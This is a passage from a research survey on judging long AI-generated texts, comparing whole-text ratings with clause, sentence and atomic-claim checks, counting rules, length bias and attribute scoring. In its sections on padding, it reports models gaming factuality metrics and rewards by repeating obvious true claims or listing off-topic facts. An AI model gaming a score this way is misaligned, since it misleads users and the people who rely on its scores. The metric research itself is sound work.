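The same study also collected the data needed for a proper test, because its raters marked both answers in a pair before choosing between them. Among pairs of unequal length, one could check how often a rater chose the longer answer after marking more faults in it than in the shorter one. CH-Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they intend to release the data.

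## Judging a long text whole or sentence by sentence

Long texts are hard to judge. To score a 200-word summary of a 5,000-word story, raters have to remember the story while deciding how much of the summary it supports. Researchers have therefore tried two methods on the same texts. Raters either give the whole text one score, or they judge each sentence or clause and a formula combines their judgments. Raters in these studies scored one text at a time, so the whole-text scores are not strictly holistic comparisons, but they depend on the same kind of overall impression.

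### Scoring summaries by the clause

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the two methods in *LONGEVAL*. They first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 had raters judge the whole summary at once, and only 12 reported how far raters agreed. Reporting is still incomplete. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that only about half of recent papers on long texts give their human evaluation guidelines.

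Krishna and colleagues took 120 summaries, some by people and some by language models, half of them of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset and half of biomedical articles from PubMed. Raters judged only faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports everything the summary states. For the whole-summary method, three raters scored each summary, from 1 to 100 for stories and from 0 to 5 for articles. For the split method, the researchers cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into units of about a clause. Three raters answered yes or no to whether the source supported each unit, and a summary's score was the share of yes answers.

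The researchers measured the spread between raters as the standard deviation of the three scores on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the scores from their average.

| Summaries | Spread, whole summary | Spread, average of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (SQuALITY) | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles (PubMed) | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with the models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
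| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Clause scores and whole-summary scores ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. The clause scores gave more precise correlations with automatic measures of quality. On PubMed, the uncertainty in those correlations averaged 0.15, compared with 0.35 for whole-summary scores.

Different people used the two methods, which weakens the comparison. The whole-summary scores for stories came from an earlier study, whose raters had helped create the dataset. For articles, Krishna and colleagues hired new raters so that judging clauses would not influence the overall scores. Some of the difference in spread could therefore come from the raters or the scales.

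### What averaging does on its own

Averaging many judgments reduces the spread between raters even if they judge no better. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, all true, and each rater wrongly rejects a clause 10% of the time, at random. If a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 30 points. The spread of an average of *n* independent verdicts is

$$\text{spread of the average} = \frac{\text{spread of one verdict}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

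With 25 clauses it is 30/5, or 6 points. The raters reject true clauses as often as before and still disagree about which ones to reject.

The agreement figures that Krishna and colleagues report for single clauses allow an estimate of how much of their gain comes from this effect. All three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of story clauses and 74% of article clauses (kappa 0.74 and 0.53). They split two against one on the rest, which gives those clauses a standard deviation of about 58 points. Combining the unanimous and split clauses gives the typical spread of one verdict. The number of clauses per summary is estimated from the researchers' remark that a 24-word summary contains two or three.

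| | Stories | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one whole-summary score | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| Spread of one clause verdict | 24 | 29 |
| Clauses per summary | 19 to 28 | 17 to 26 |
| Spread expected from averaging alone | 4.6 to 5.6 | 5.8 to 7.1 |
| Spread that the study measured | 6.8 | 7.3 |

On this rough calculation, averaging can explain the whole gain. Raters disagreed more in their verdicts on a single clause than in their scores for a whole summary, and the measured spread after averaging was slightly larger than independent errors would produce. That would happen if some raters are consistently stricter than others, because averaging over clauses does not remove a rater's strictness.

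The lower spread is still useful to anyone who needs a stable score. Raters who score a whole summary have to combine many small impressions, and they seem to do it less consistently than a formula. But the lower spread does not show that raters agreed more about what was wrong with a summary, and neither low spread nor high agreement proves that raters track quality. The narrower uncertainty in the correlations is better evidence, because a method that could not tell summaries apart would not produce it.

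Measured agreement between annotators also depends on the unit being compared. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), people marked errors in generated text, and the researchers measured agreement on the same marks at three levels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha was 0.37 for single tokens, 0.58 for whole texts and 0.90 for the total number of errors per system. The researchers reasonably take the last figure as confirmation that their ranking of systems is sound, but it doesn't make the individual marks reliable.

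The unit used to calculate rater agreement can reverse a comparison between protocols. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored segments of Korean translations, either alone or as part of a document. The raters who saw a coherent document had the highest agreement of any group when it was calculated per document and the lowest when it was calculated per segment.

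### Judging half the clauses

Judging every clause takes time, so Krishna and colleagues used their existing verdicts to test whether judging half the clauses would give similar scores. For each summary, they drew a random half of each rater's verdicts and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. The two rankings of summaries matched closely, with a Kendall's τ (a measure of how far two rankings agree, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 to 0.89. Because the half is part of the whole, τ would be about 0.5 even if clause scores were pure noise.

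When each rater judged only half the clauses, the spread between raters increased by 30–40%. Halving the number of independent verdicts should increase it by about 41% (a factor of the square root of 2), so this result also fits the averaging explanation, although each rater's half contained different clauses, which adds some spread. On PubMed, whole-summary scores varied less than clause scores when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

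Judging half the clauses would probably take more than half the time. In a separate test on stories, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall but 116 seconds for each of the first five, presumably because they were still learning the source. Most of the raters the researchers questioned said they had to read the entire document, and they would still have to do so with fewer clauses to judge.

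The paper does not compare the total time the two methods take, but its figures allow an estimate. The instructions for whole summaries suggested 35 minutes for three summaries of the same article, or just under 12 minutes each. At 41 seconds per clause, rating a PubMed summary would take about 12 to 18 minutes. The clause raters charged $15 to $16.50 an hour and the whole-summary raters $20, so the cost per summary was probably similar.

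By the same square-root rule, averaging whole-summary scores from 2.6 raters would reduce the spread on PubMed from 11.8 to 7.3, the spread of the clause judgments. Where the models couldn't copy long phrases, matching the clause judgments' spread would take 1.6 raters. Clause judgments therefore seem to give a more stable score for the money, but the advantage is smaller than the drop in spread suggests.

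Splitting a text into clauses does not make up for unsuitable raters. In trials with deliberately inserted errors, freelancers with professional writing experience classified about 90% of clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers classified 62% correctly, with a kappa of 0.15. Guessing would give 50%.

### Physicians who judged the same answers both ways

A later study avoids the problem of different raters. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge answers to 100 questions that patients had asked through K Health, an online clinic. Each question had three answers, written by a physician, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. Three physicians judged each of the 300 answers.

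The physicians used a five-point scale to rate correctness (agreeing with current medical knowledge), relevance (addressing the patient's question) and communicating risks (mentioning dangers and reasons to avoid a treatment). They rated whole answers in one set of sessions and up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer in the other, with each sentence highlighted in its context. They rated some answers whole first and others by sentence first, so that practice would not favour either method.

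Bologna and colleagues reduced the ratings to three levels and calculated kappa for the sentence sessions in two ways. The first compared the ratings of single sentences. The second combined each physician's sentence ratings into a rating of the whole answer. An answer counted as correct only if no sentence was incorrect, as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant, and as having the third quality if at least one sentence was about risks.

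| Quality | Whole answers | Single sentences | Verdicts built from sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Splitting the answers raised agreement on correctness and lowered it sharply on relevance. For risks, the result depended on how the researchers combined the ratings, so they drew no conclusion.

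The 0.90 measures agreement on single sentences, so averaging can't explain it. But it is a Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement by the number of categories, here one in three, regardless of how often raters use each category. A value of 0.90 means that physicians gave the same rating about 93% of the time, compared with about 83% for whole answers. They also judged almost every sentence correct, and two raters who each marked a random 96% of sentences as correct would agree about 92% of the time. The high kappa mostly reflects how few errors the physicians found, and is weaker evidence that they would agree on which sentences were wrong.

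By contrast, a small test of self-consistency mostly favored judging whole answers. Each physician judged six answers again at the end of the study. On correctness, their second ratings matched their first 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. On relevance, they matched 86% and 64% of the time. Only on risks were sentence ratings more consistent (67%, against 47% for whole answers). Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that six answers are too few to be conclusive.

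### Why relevance depends on the whole answer

One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic, and whether it would affect a baby. In one sentence of the answer, the physician wrote that doctors use the drug for severe acne that other treatments have not helped. Another physician can check that sentence against medical knowledge without reading the rest of the answer. Its relevance is harder to judge, because the patient didn't ask what the drug treats, but the information helps explain how it differs from an antibiotic. Three physicians could agree that the whole answer addresses the question and still disagree about whether this sentence is relevant.

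Judging risks is different because a rater has to notice what is missing. A statement that Accutane is not an antibiotic contains no warning, and it doesn't need one if another sentence covers the risk of birth defects. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is why agreement on risks stayed low under both methods, and they propose trying checklists.

In the error-marking study by Wu and colleagues, raters also agreed less on relevance than on facts, but they agreed on relevance far more than the physicians did. Wu's raters had a reference answer for each question, while the physicians had a codebook of definitions and examples, which left more to their judgment. For relevance, a fixed standard for each question may matter more than the size of the unit being rated, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

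The translation experiment shows that scoring segments one at a time can entirely miss whether a document is consistent. Kim and colleagues took translations by nine systems and one person and built mixed documents in which each segment could come from a different system, so a document might switch between levels of politeness or spell a name in several ways. Ten translators, with the full document on the screen, scored each segment out of 100 and marked its errors. Coherent documents averaged 86.1 and mixed ones 86.9. But when three raters compared a coherent and a mixed version of the same passage and chose which looked like the work of one translator, they picked the coherent one 87% of the time.

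The raters could evidently see the inconsistency when asked about it, but the scoring form had no place to record it, so the averaged segment scores couldn't reflect the problem. Adding one question about the whole document might be enough, but Kim and colleagues did not test this alongside the segment scores.

### Shorter answers and the pull of length

The physicians' ratings are the most direct evidence so far that splitting a judgment can reduce length bias. The two models' answers were longer on average than those physicians wrote, and the whole-answer ratings rose with length on all three qualities.

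| Who wrote the answer | Average length (tokens) | Correctness, whole | Relevance, whole | Relevance, by sentence | Risks, whole | Risks, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

In the sentence sessions, physicians' answers scored 0.99 for correctness, about level with the models' answers. The gap in relevance narrowed, and the gap in risks almost disappeared. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters had mistaken length and a more elaborate style for correctness, and that judging one sentence at a time helped them tell the difference.

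The explanation is plausible, particularly for correctness, since a short answer with no false statements is as correct as a long one. But the models also differed in style, and the whole-answer ratings may have penalised genuine omissions. A physician who takes "correct" to include "not missing anything important" could, without bias, give a short answer a lower rating for leaving something important out. Rating individual sentences doesn't capture omissions, so it may remove this fair criticism along with the bias.

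### Time, effort and sampling

The physicians took an average of 460 seconds to judge an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds to judge it whole. They rated the instructions as easier to follow for whole answers (3.05 out of 5) than for sentences (2.56). Their confidence in their ratings was almost the same, at 3.37 for whole answers and 3.40 for sentences.

At the end of the study, all six filled in a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a seven-point scale. They found judging sentence by sentence more mentally demanding than judging whole texts (4.50 against 4.00) and said it took more effort (4.83 against 4.00). But they also felt slightly more successful at it (6.33 against 6.00) and less frustrated (1.50 against 2.50). One physician preferred it because the ratings had more depth, while another complained about having to put each highlighted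 sentence back into context. With six respondents, these differences are only suggestive.

To see whether the cost could be reduced, Bologna and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if the physicians had judged only three sentences per answer. These scores correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Scores varied less between raters than whole-answer ratings did on correctness and risks, and slightly more on relevance. The researchers conclude that three sentences give comparable results for half the cost, which brings the time down to about that of rating a whole answer.

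The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three sentences are half of the six and even random scores would give a correlation of about 0.7. The saving is also an estimate, since the physicians actually judged six sentences. If the first sentence takes longest, as the first clauses did for Krishna and colleagues, three sentences would take more than half as long as six. Sampling can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but it may miss a dangerous sentence in a particular answer.

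### When a whole-text label hides a false sentence

Under a strict definition of faithfulness, a summary with even one false sentence is unfaithful. Researchers test automatic fact-checkers on summaries that each carry a single label, faithful or unfaithful, and usually assume that the labels follow this rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that raters often don't apply it. Checking every sentence is tiring, so a rater may form an overall impression and accept a summary because most of it is right. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is false, the sentence labels are 1, 1 and 0. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary is unfaithful, but a rater who goes by the average gets 0.67 and calls it faithful.

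Averaging would also favour longer texts. One false sentence lowers the average to 0.67 in a three-sentence summary but only to 0.90 in a ten-sentence one, so a writer could offset a mistake by adding true sentences.

Zhang and colleagues had no human labels for single sentences, so they used five AI models as judges, each labelling every sentence as faithful or not. They then tested whether the minimum or the average of those labels correlated better with the whole-summary label. With perfect judges and strict raters, the minimum would have a correlation of 1 and the average would have slightly less, about 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which 90% of sentences are true.

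Because that gap is small, mistakes by the judges could reverse it. A single false alarm lowers a faithful summary's minimum score from 1 to 0 but lowers its average only slightly. The researchers therefore calculated how many mistakes the test could tolerate, and compared the judges' labels for 492 sentences with their own. The judges were wrong on 10% to 29% of the sentences, depending on the model and the collection. These estimates are all below the limits, but on the news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) the limit was 17.5% and every judge's margin of error extends above it, so the result is less certain there than the researchers state.

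They ran it on four collections.

| Collection | Judges for which the average matched the label better | "Faithful" summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Where the whole-text labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 39% from ratings of whole summaries, the rest from labels on errors |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | Mostly from labels on claims, sentences or error spans |
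| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 32% from ratings of whole summaries, the rest from finer labels |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | No rater: original summaries count as faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones |

The researchers also reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labeled faithful. They confirmed 61 (78%) as errors, which is good evidence that many labels in these collections are wrong by the strict standard.

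It is weaker evidence that people average. The two collections with the clearest results contain few or no human judgments of whole texts, according to the paper's own account of its data (last column). In HaluEval, some of the confirmed errors are stray website text in the original summaries, which nobody had checked. Results were mixed in the two collections that do include ratings of whole summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small gap does not rule out the bias. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average led by only 0.03 even when 60% of labels came from averaging.

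A second test is closer to the hypothesis because it uses labels that people gave to single sentences, in two other collections. An AI model broke each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the same judges checked them. In all ten comparisons, the average of the claim scores matched the human label better than the minimum did. All five judges flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had called faithful in one collection and 9.8% in the other. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. One confirmed sentence said that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source recorded only a majority. If those small samples are typical, about one "faithful" sentence in twenty contains an error that checking each claim would catch.

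All of this work uses AI judges in place of people. A direct test of the hypothesis would need the same raters to judge both the sentences and the whole text. The CQA-Eval physicians did both, and they were harsher on whole answers than on sentences, at least for correctness. They rated other physicians' answers 0.78 as wholes and 0.99 sentence by sentence. A rater's overall impression can evidently be either stricter or more lenient than their ratings of the parts, depending on what shapes it. The physicians may have been stricter on whole answers because the answers were short.

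## Checking atomic claims, and what the counting rule does to length

A sentence can be partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. They therefore had people check atomic claims one by one and scored each text by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Many later methods copy this one.

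Two invented answers to the same question show how such scores work. Answer A makes 5 claims, all supported. Answer B makes 20 claims, of which 16 are supported. The raters' verdicts stay the same while the counting rule changes.

### How FActScore splits and checks a text

Min and colleagues asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which can search the web. A program cut each biography into sentences, and InstructGPT broke the sentences into atomic claims. Human annotators then corrected the list, splitting InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

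Other freelancers, with experience in fact-checking, gave each claim one of three labels. "Supported" meant that English Wikipedia backed the claim, and "not supported" covered both contradiction and silence. "Irrelevant" covered claims with no bearing on the person and claims that depended on an earlier false one. For example, if an actress never appeared in a certain programme, the claim that it is a TV show becomes irrelevant. The score of a text *y* is

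$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of all claims}}$$

A therefore gets 1.0 and B gets 0.8. A system's FActScore is the average over the texts it wrote, excluding prompts it declined to answer. InstructGPT got 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These figures match the published label counts only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so in the human scoring an irrelevant claim lowered the score as much as a false one.

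Two raters labelled the claims in a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of them for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Correcting for chance with the published label shares gives kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia page calls him one but also says that someone else had invented the metal detector decades earlier.

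Checking cost about $4 per text. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so a biography of 110 to 155 words with 26 to 41 claims would have taken 10 to 16 minutes. Nobody scored each biography as a whole, so the study doesn't measure how much time splitting the text into claims added.

### Raters who split the same text differently

The high agreement is between raters who labeled the same list of claims. It doesn't show whether two people would have written the same list, and the score depends on the list. Suppose one rater divides B's true content into 8 broad claims and another divides it into 32 narrow ones, while both list the same 4 false claims. The first list gives a score of 8/12, or 0.67, and the second gives 32/36, or 0.89.

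In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025), two people independently split three German administrative documents into atomic claims. Their agreement varied widely even after several rounds of revising the guidelines. They differed over how finely to divide conditions and lists joined by "and", and over how much context to repeat in each claim. Making a claim stand on its own tends to make it long, so short claims often depend on their neighbours. The sample is small, and official rules are harder to split than biographies because they contain many conditions.

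Other studies report better agreement. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators edited claims that a machine had drafted from dialogue. On average, 75% of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both, probably partly because they started from the same draft. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports 92% agreement on how to divide statements into claims. Yet annotators can agree on the number of claims without agreeing on what the claims are. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators of scientific papers found the same number of claims per sentence in 93% of cases, but Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.65 for the subjects and objects of those claims and 0.46 for the predicates.

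Agreement on verdicts is usually higher, but it drops when claims are hard. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) gave three people 50 claims with search results for each, and all three agreed on 82%, with a kappa of 0.73. In *VeriTrail* (2025), alpha dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure. Some of those disagreements were mistakes, and others were reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence.

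An unsupported claim is often one that the raters could not settle. Song and colleagues' annotators judged 320 claims. Search results contradicted only 9 and were inconclusive for 135, and the researchers counted both groups as unsupported. Some of B's four "errors" could therefore be true statements that nobody found evidence for.

Annotators have less work if a machine labels every claim and people review only the doubtful ones. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims. It was right about 90% of the time when it labeled a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it labeled one false or unverifiable. People rechecked only the claims labeled false or unverifiable, which raised accuracy on one set of answers from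 78% to 91%. The remaining errors are probably mostly false claims labeled true, because nobody reviewed the claims that the machine had accepted.

### Summaries checked against a reference

FActScore checks only the claims a text makes, so it doesn't measure what the text leaves out. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, started instead from human-written reference summaries of news articles and dialogues. They listed the facts in each reference as atomic content units, and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers checked which of these units appeared in each machine-written summary. The score is the share of the reference's units that the summary contains.

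The same pool of workers also gave 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles overall scores from 1 to 5, under three sets of instructions. The paper reports how these scores correlated with summary length across the systems. For the unit scores, the table's correlations are calculated from the paper's averages for each system on 500 articles.

| What the workers judged | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with length |
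|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, without seeing the article | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Overall quality, against the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Overall similarity to the reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Single units, before a length penalty | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Single units, after a length penalty | 0.75 | 0.06 |

Alpha was 0.75 for both single units and whole summaries, but only 0.27 when workers gave each summary one overall score for similarity to the reference. Averaging can't explain the higher agreement, since alpha was just as high for single units. Although the scales differ, this is good evidence that annotators agree more when asked whether a specific fact is present than when asked how similar two texts are.

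The overall scores also appear to depend little on the article. Workers who had not seen it ranked the systems almost the same way as workers who had (a correlation of 0.93), and both groups favoured longer summaries.

Splitting did not remove the link with length, however. Before the penalty, unit scores still rose with length at 0.76, partly for a good reason, since a longer summary has room for more of the reference's facts. The penalty removed the link. It multiplies the score of any summary longer than its reference by

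$$e^{(1-L)/s}$$

where *L* is the summary's length divided by the reference's and *s* sets how lenient the penalty is. The system with the longest summaries, at 78 words on average, led the one with the shortest, at 56 words, by 44.5 to 36.4 before the penalty and by only 34.9 to 34.1 after it. The workers' marks were the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues chose *s* separately for each dataset so that scores and length would be as little correlated as possible. The values were 2, 5 and 0.5, so a summary twice as long as its reference loses 39%, 18% or 86% of its score, respectively. Removing this correlation also removes any credit that longer summaries had earned. Comparisons by vote have the same problem. On the 100 articles used for the overall scores, the correlation after the penalty was −0.30, so the adjustment may have favoured shorter summaries there.

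Annotation time can be roughly estimated from pay. Workers earned $0.15 to $0.55 for matching units to one summary, which is 45 seconds to almost 3 minutes at the target rate of $12 an hour. Giving overall scores to all the systems' summaries of one article paid $1 to $3, or about 25 to 75 seconds per summary if there were 12. Matching units seems to have taken about twice as long. The researchers also spent 2 to 5 minutes writing the units for each reference, but could reuse them for every new system.

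### The same two answers under five counting rules

Researchers can combine the verdicts on A and B in several ways. The last column of the table shows B with 10 true but irrelevant claims added, when raters check only whether each claim is true.

| Counting rule | A: 5 of 5 supported | B: 16 of 20 supported | B padded: 26 of 30 supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
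| Number of errors | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Number supported | 5 | 16 | 26 |
| All claims must hold (1 or 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 with a target of 10 claims | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

A ranks higher on the share of claims supported, the error count and the all-or-nothing rule, while B ranks higher on the number supported and the F1 score. The raters' verdicts are compatible with either ranking, so decomposition has not settled whether the longer answer is better.

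The F1 score, which Song and colleagues used, combines two quantities. Precision *P* is the share of claims that are supported. Recall *R* is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, with a maximum of 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A has a precision of 1 but a recall of 5/10, so its score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. B has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its score is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or 0.89.

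A simpler rule would subtract a fixed penalty for each error from the number of supported claims. A has no errors, so it scores 5 whatever the penalty. B scores 16 minus four times the penalty, so it beats A as long as an error counts for less than 2.75 supported claims. For a list of film credits, B is probably the better answer. For drug doses, a reader might want a much higher penalty, which would put A ahead.

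The counting rule also affects how real models compare. Min and colleagues used an automatic version of FActScore to estimate scores for a dozen language models. Two small ones, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had about 40% of their claims supported, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. A Vicuna biography therefore had about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with about 7 and 10 for Alpaca.

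Scoring a text by the proportion of its claims that are correct can also work against long texts. In all three systems that people checked, later parts of a biography contained more errors than earlier ones. A writer who stops after the best-known facts therefore gets a higher score than one who continues with the same care into obscure ones. The rule can thus replace raters' bias toward long texts with a bias toward short ones.

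### Why padding pays

Adding a true claim raises the share of supported claims whenever that share is below 1, so 10 true but irrelevant claims lift B from 0.8 to 0.87. The effect on A is greater under the F1 score. The same addition gives A 15 supported claims, enough to meet the target, and raises its score from 0.67 to 1.0, although the added claims tell the reader nothing useful.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model can exploit this. They asked a model to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. Such text can score above 80%, while people gave ChatGPT's ordinary biographies 58.3%. The splitting step can also create redundant claims on its own. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier automatic method, had extracted four overlapping claims about one museum, including that Longwood House "is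 a place".

Training makes the problem worse because the model learns to produce whatever the rule rewards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta with automatic claim checks as the reward. When the reward was the share of claims that were supported, the models wrote much shorter and less detailed answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law, almost none of them about him.

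How well relevance labels close this loophole depends on whether irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. If they do, as in the human FActScore, padding lowers B's score from 0.8 to 16/30, or 0.53. If the rater deletes them, the padded B gets 16/20, or 0.8, the same as without padding, so the writer gains nothing from it. The automatic FActScore checks only whether a claim is true, so it lacks protection against padding, as did the model that Wu and colleagues trained without a relevance reward.

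### Remedies, and the length each one assumes

The simplest correction is to penalize short texts. By default, the FActScore software lowers the score of any text with fewer than 10 claims, according to its documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. A common form of this penalty, borrowed from machine translation, multiplies the score by *e* to the power of (1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of claims. A's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.37, and B's would stay at 0.8. This assumes that 10 claims is the right threshold for every question, so an answer that needs only a name and a date would be penalized for being short.

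Setting a target number of claims, *K*, relies on the same kind of assumption, and a small change in *K* can reverse the ranking. With *K* = 6, A scores 0.91 and beats B's 0.89. With *K* = 7, A falls to 0.83 and ranks below B.

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each type of question. This avoids an arbitrary number but makes the target depend on the models being tested. If every model made more claims, *K* would rise, and a concise answer that had previously contained enough claims would lose recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that researchers accept such a substitute because nobody can list all the facts that a good answer to an open question should contain.

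When a complete list of facts exists, recall can replace the target. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explanations of motor races against structured data on pit stops, tyres and results. It measures how many of the facts that mattered appear in the explanation, because a model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact. The list then determines the right length, although someone still has to decide which facts matter.

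For training, Chen and colleagues added two terms to the share of claims supported. One grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, so each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. The other gives a bonus if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. By their formula, a weight above about 0.07 on the logarithmic term is enough for B to overtake A. On six sets of test questions, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while its answers contained 23% more supported claims.

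Those figures come from automatic checks. The relevance bonus also depends on a machine judge's holistic comparison, so any preference the judge has for length or polish can re-enter through the bonus. The researchers describe it as a guardrail against less helpful answers, and it may work well as one, but it doesn't test the relevance of each claim.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the stricter all-or-nothing approach. Its reward for long answers includes a credit given only if every claim is supported, so A would earn the credit and B would not. The reward also includes a penalty for irrelevant or thin content, which an AI judge sets using a reference. What counts as enough content therefore depends on the reference and how the judge reads it.

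Jiang and colleagues changed which claims count instead of adjusting the total. Their method drops any claim that another selected claim already implies, so repeating a fact adds nothing to the score. It also gives almost no weight to claims that are true of nearly anyone, such as that the subject is a person. The method assumes that specific new information is worth including, so ten precise facts about immigration law could still count in an answer about Leon Wildes. An optional relevance filter addresses this, but whether added length is justified then depends again on judging relevance, and raters tend to agree less about relevance than about facts.

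### What a list of claims leaves out

Min and colleagues print a biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession, her half-brother became king, and she was queen from 1553. It never mentions how she returned to the succession. A reader would notice this gap, even though every claim is true. Checking against a list of expected facts would catch the omission only if the list included her return.

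True claims can mislead in combination. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) considers paragraphs that combine facts about different people with the same name. Each claim can be true of one of them while the paragraph describes a person who never existed. Checking each claim separately gives such a paragraph a high score.

Counting claims also ignores organisation and emphasis. Putting B's 20 claims in random order would not change its result under any rule in the table. Most of these rules give each claim equal weight, an assumption that FActScore took from LongEval. A wrong year of birth then counts as much as a wrong cause of death, and an answer that spends most of its length on a minor point is not penalised if the details are correct.

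Some content can't be divided without changing its meaning. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Its parts can't stand alone because the claim is about how they are connected. Other texts contain almost nothing to check. Song and colleagues' method found only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in stories by GPT-4, so a score for fiction would depend on a few incidental statements, as it would for advice or opinion.

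Claim checking should be less affected by a text's style, since a rater who sees a bare statement can't be impressed by headings or a confident tone. None of these studies tested this by varying a text's style while keeping its claims the same. However, Schmidt and colleagues found that language models often dropped conditions when they split a text into claims. If "Applicants under 25 need a second form" becomes "Applicants need a second form", a rater will mark a correct answer wrong, and a writer who carefully stated the claim's limits will be penalized.

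## Scoring separate qualities, and the pull of confident writing

Attribute rating also works on texts with few claims to check, such as stories and advice. The best-documented case is HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. Its researchers published their instructions to raters, the rater agreement figures and the weights they used to combine the scores.

### Five scores for one answer

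Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) worried in *HelpSteer* that models trained only on which answer people chose can learn to prefer answers just because they are long. They had an NVIDIA model write four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 American raters scored the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with one rater per answer, and 37,120 rated answers remained after quality checks. The definitions below paraphrase the fuller instructions that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) wrote for the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*.

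| Attribute | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does exactly what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language that a child can follow | Language of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Very long, wordy or detailed for what the user asked |

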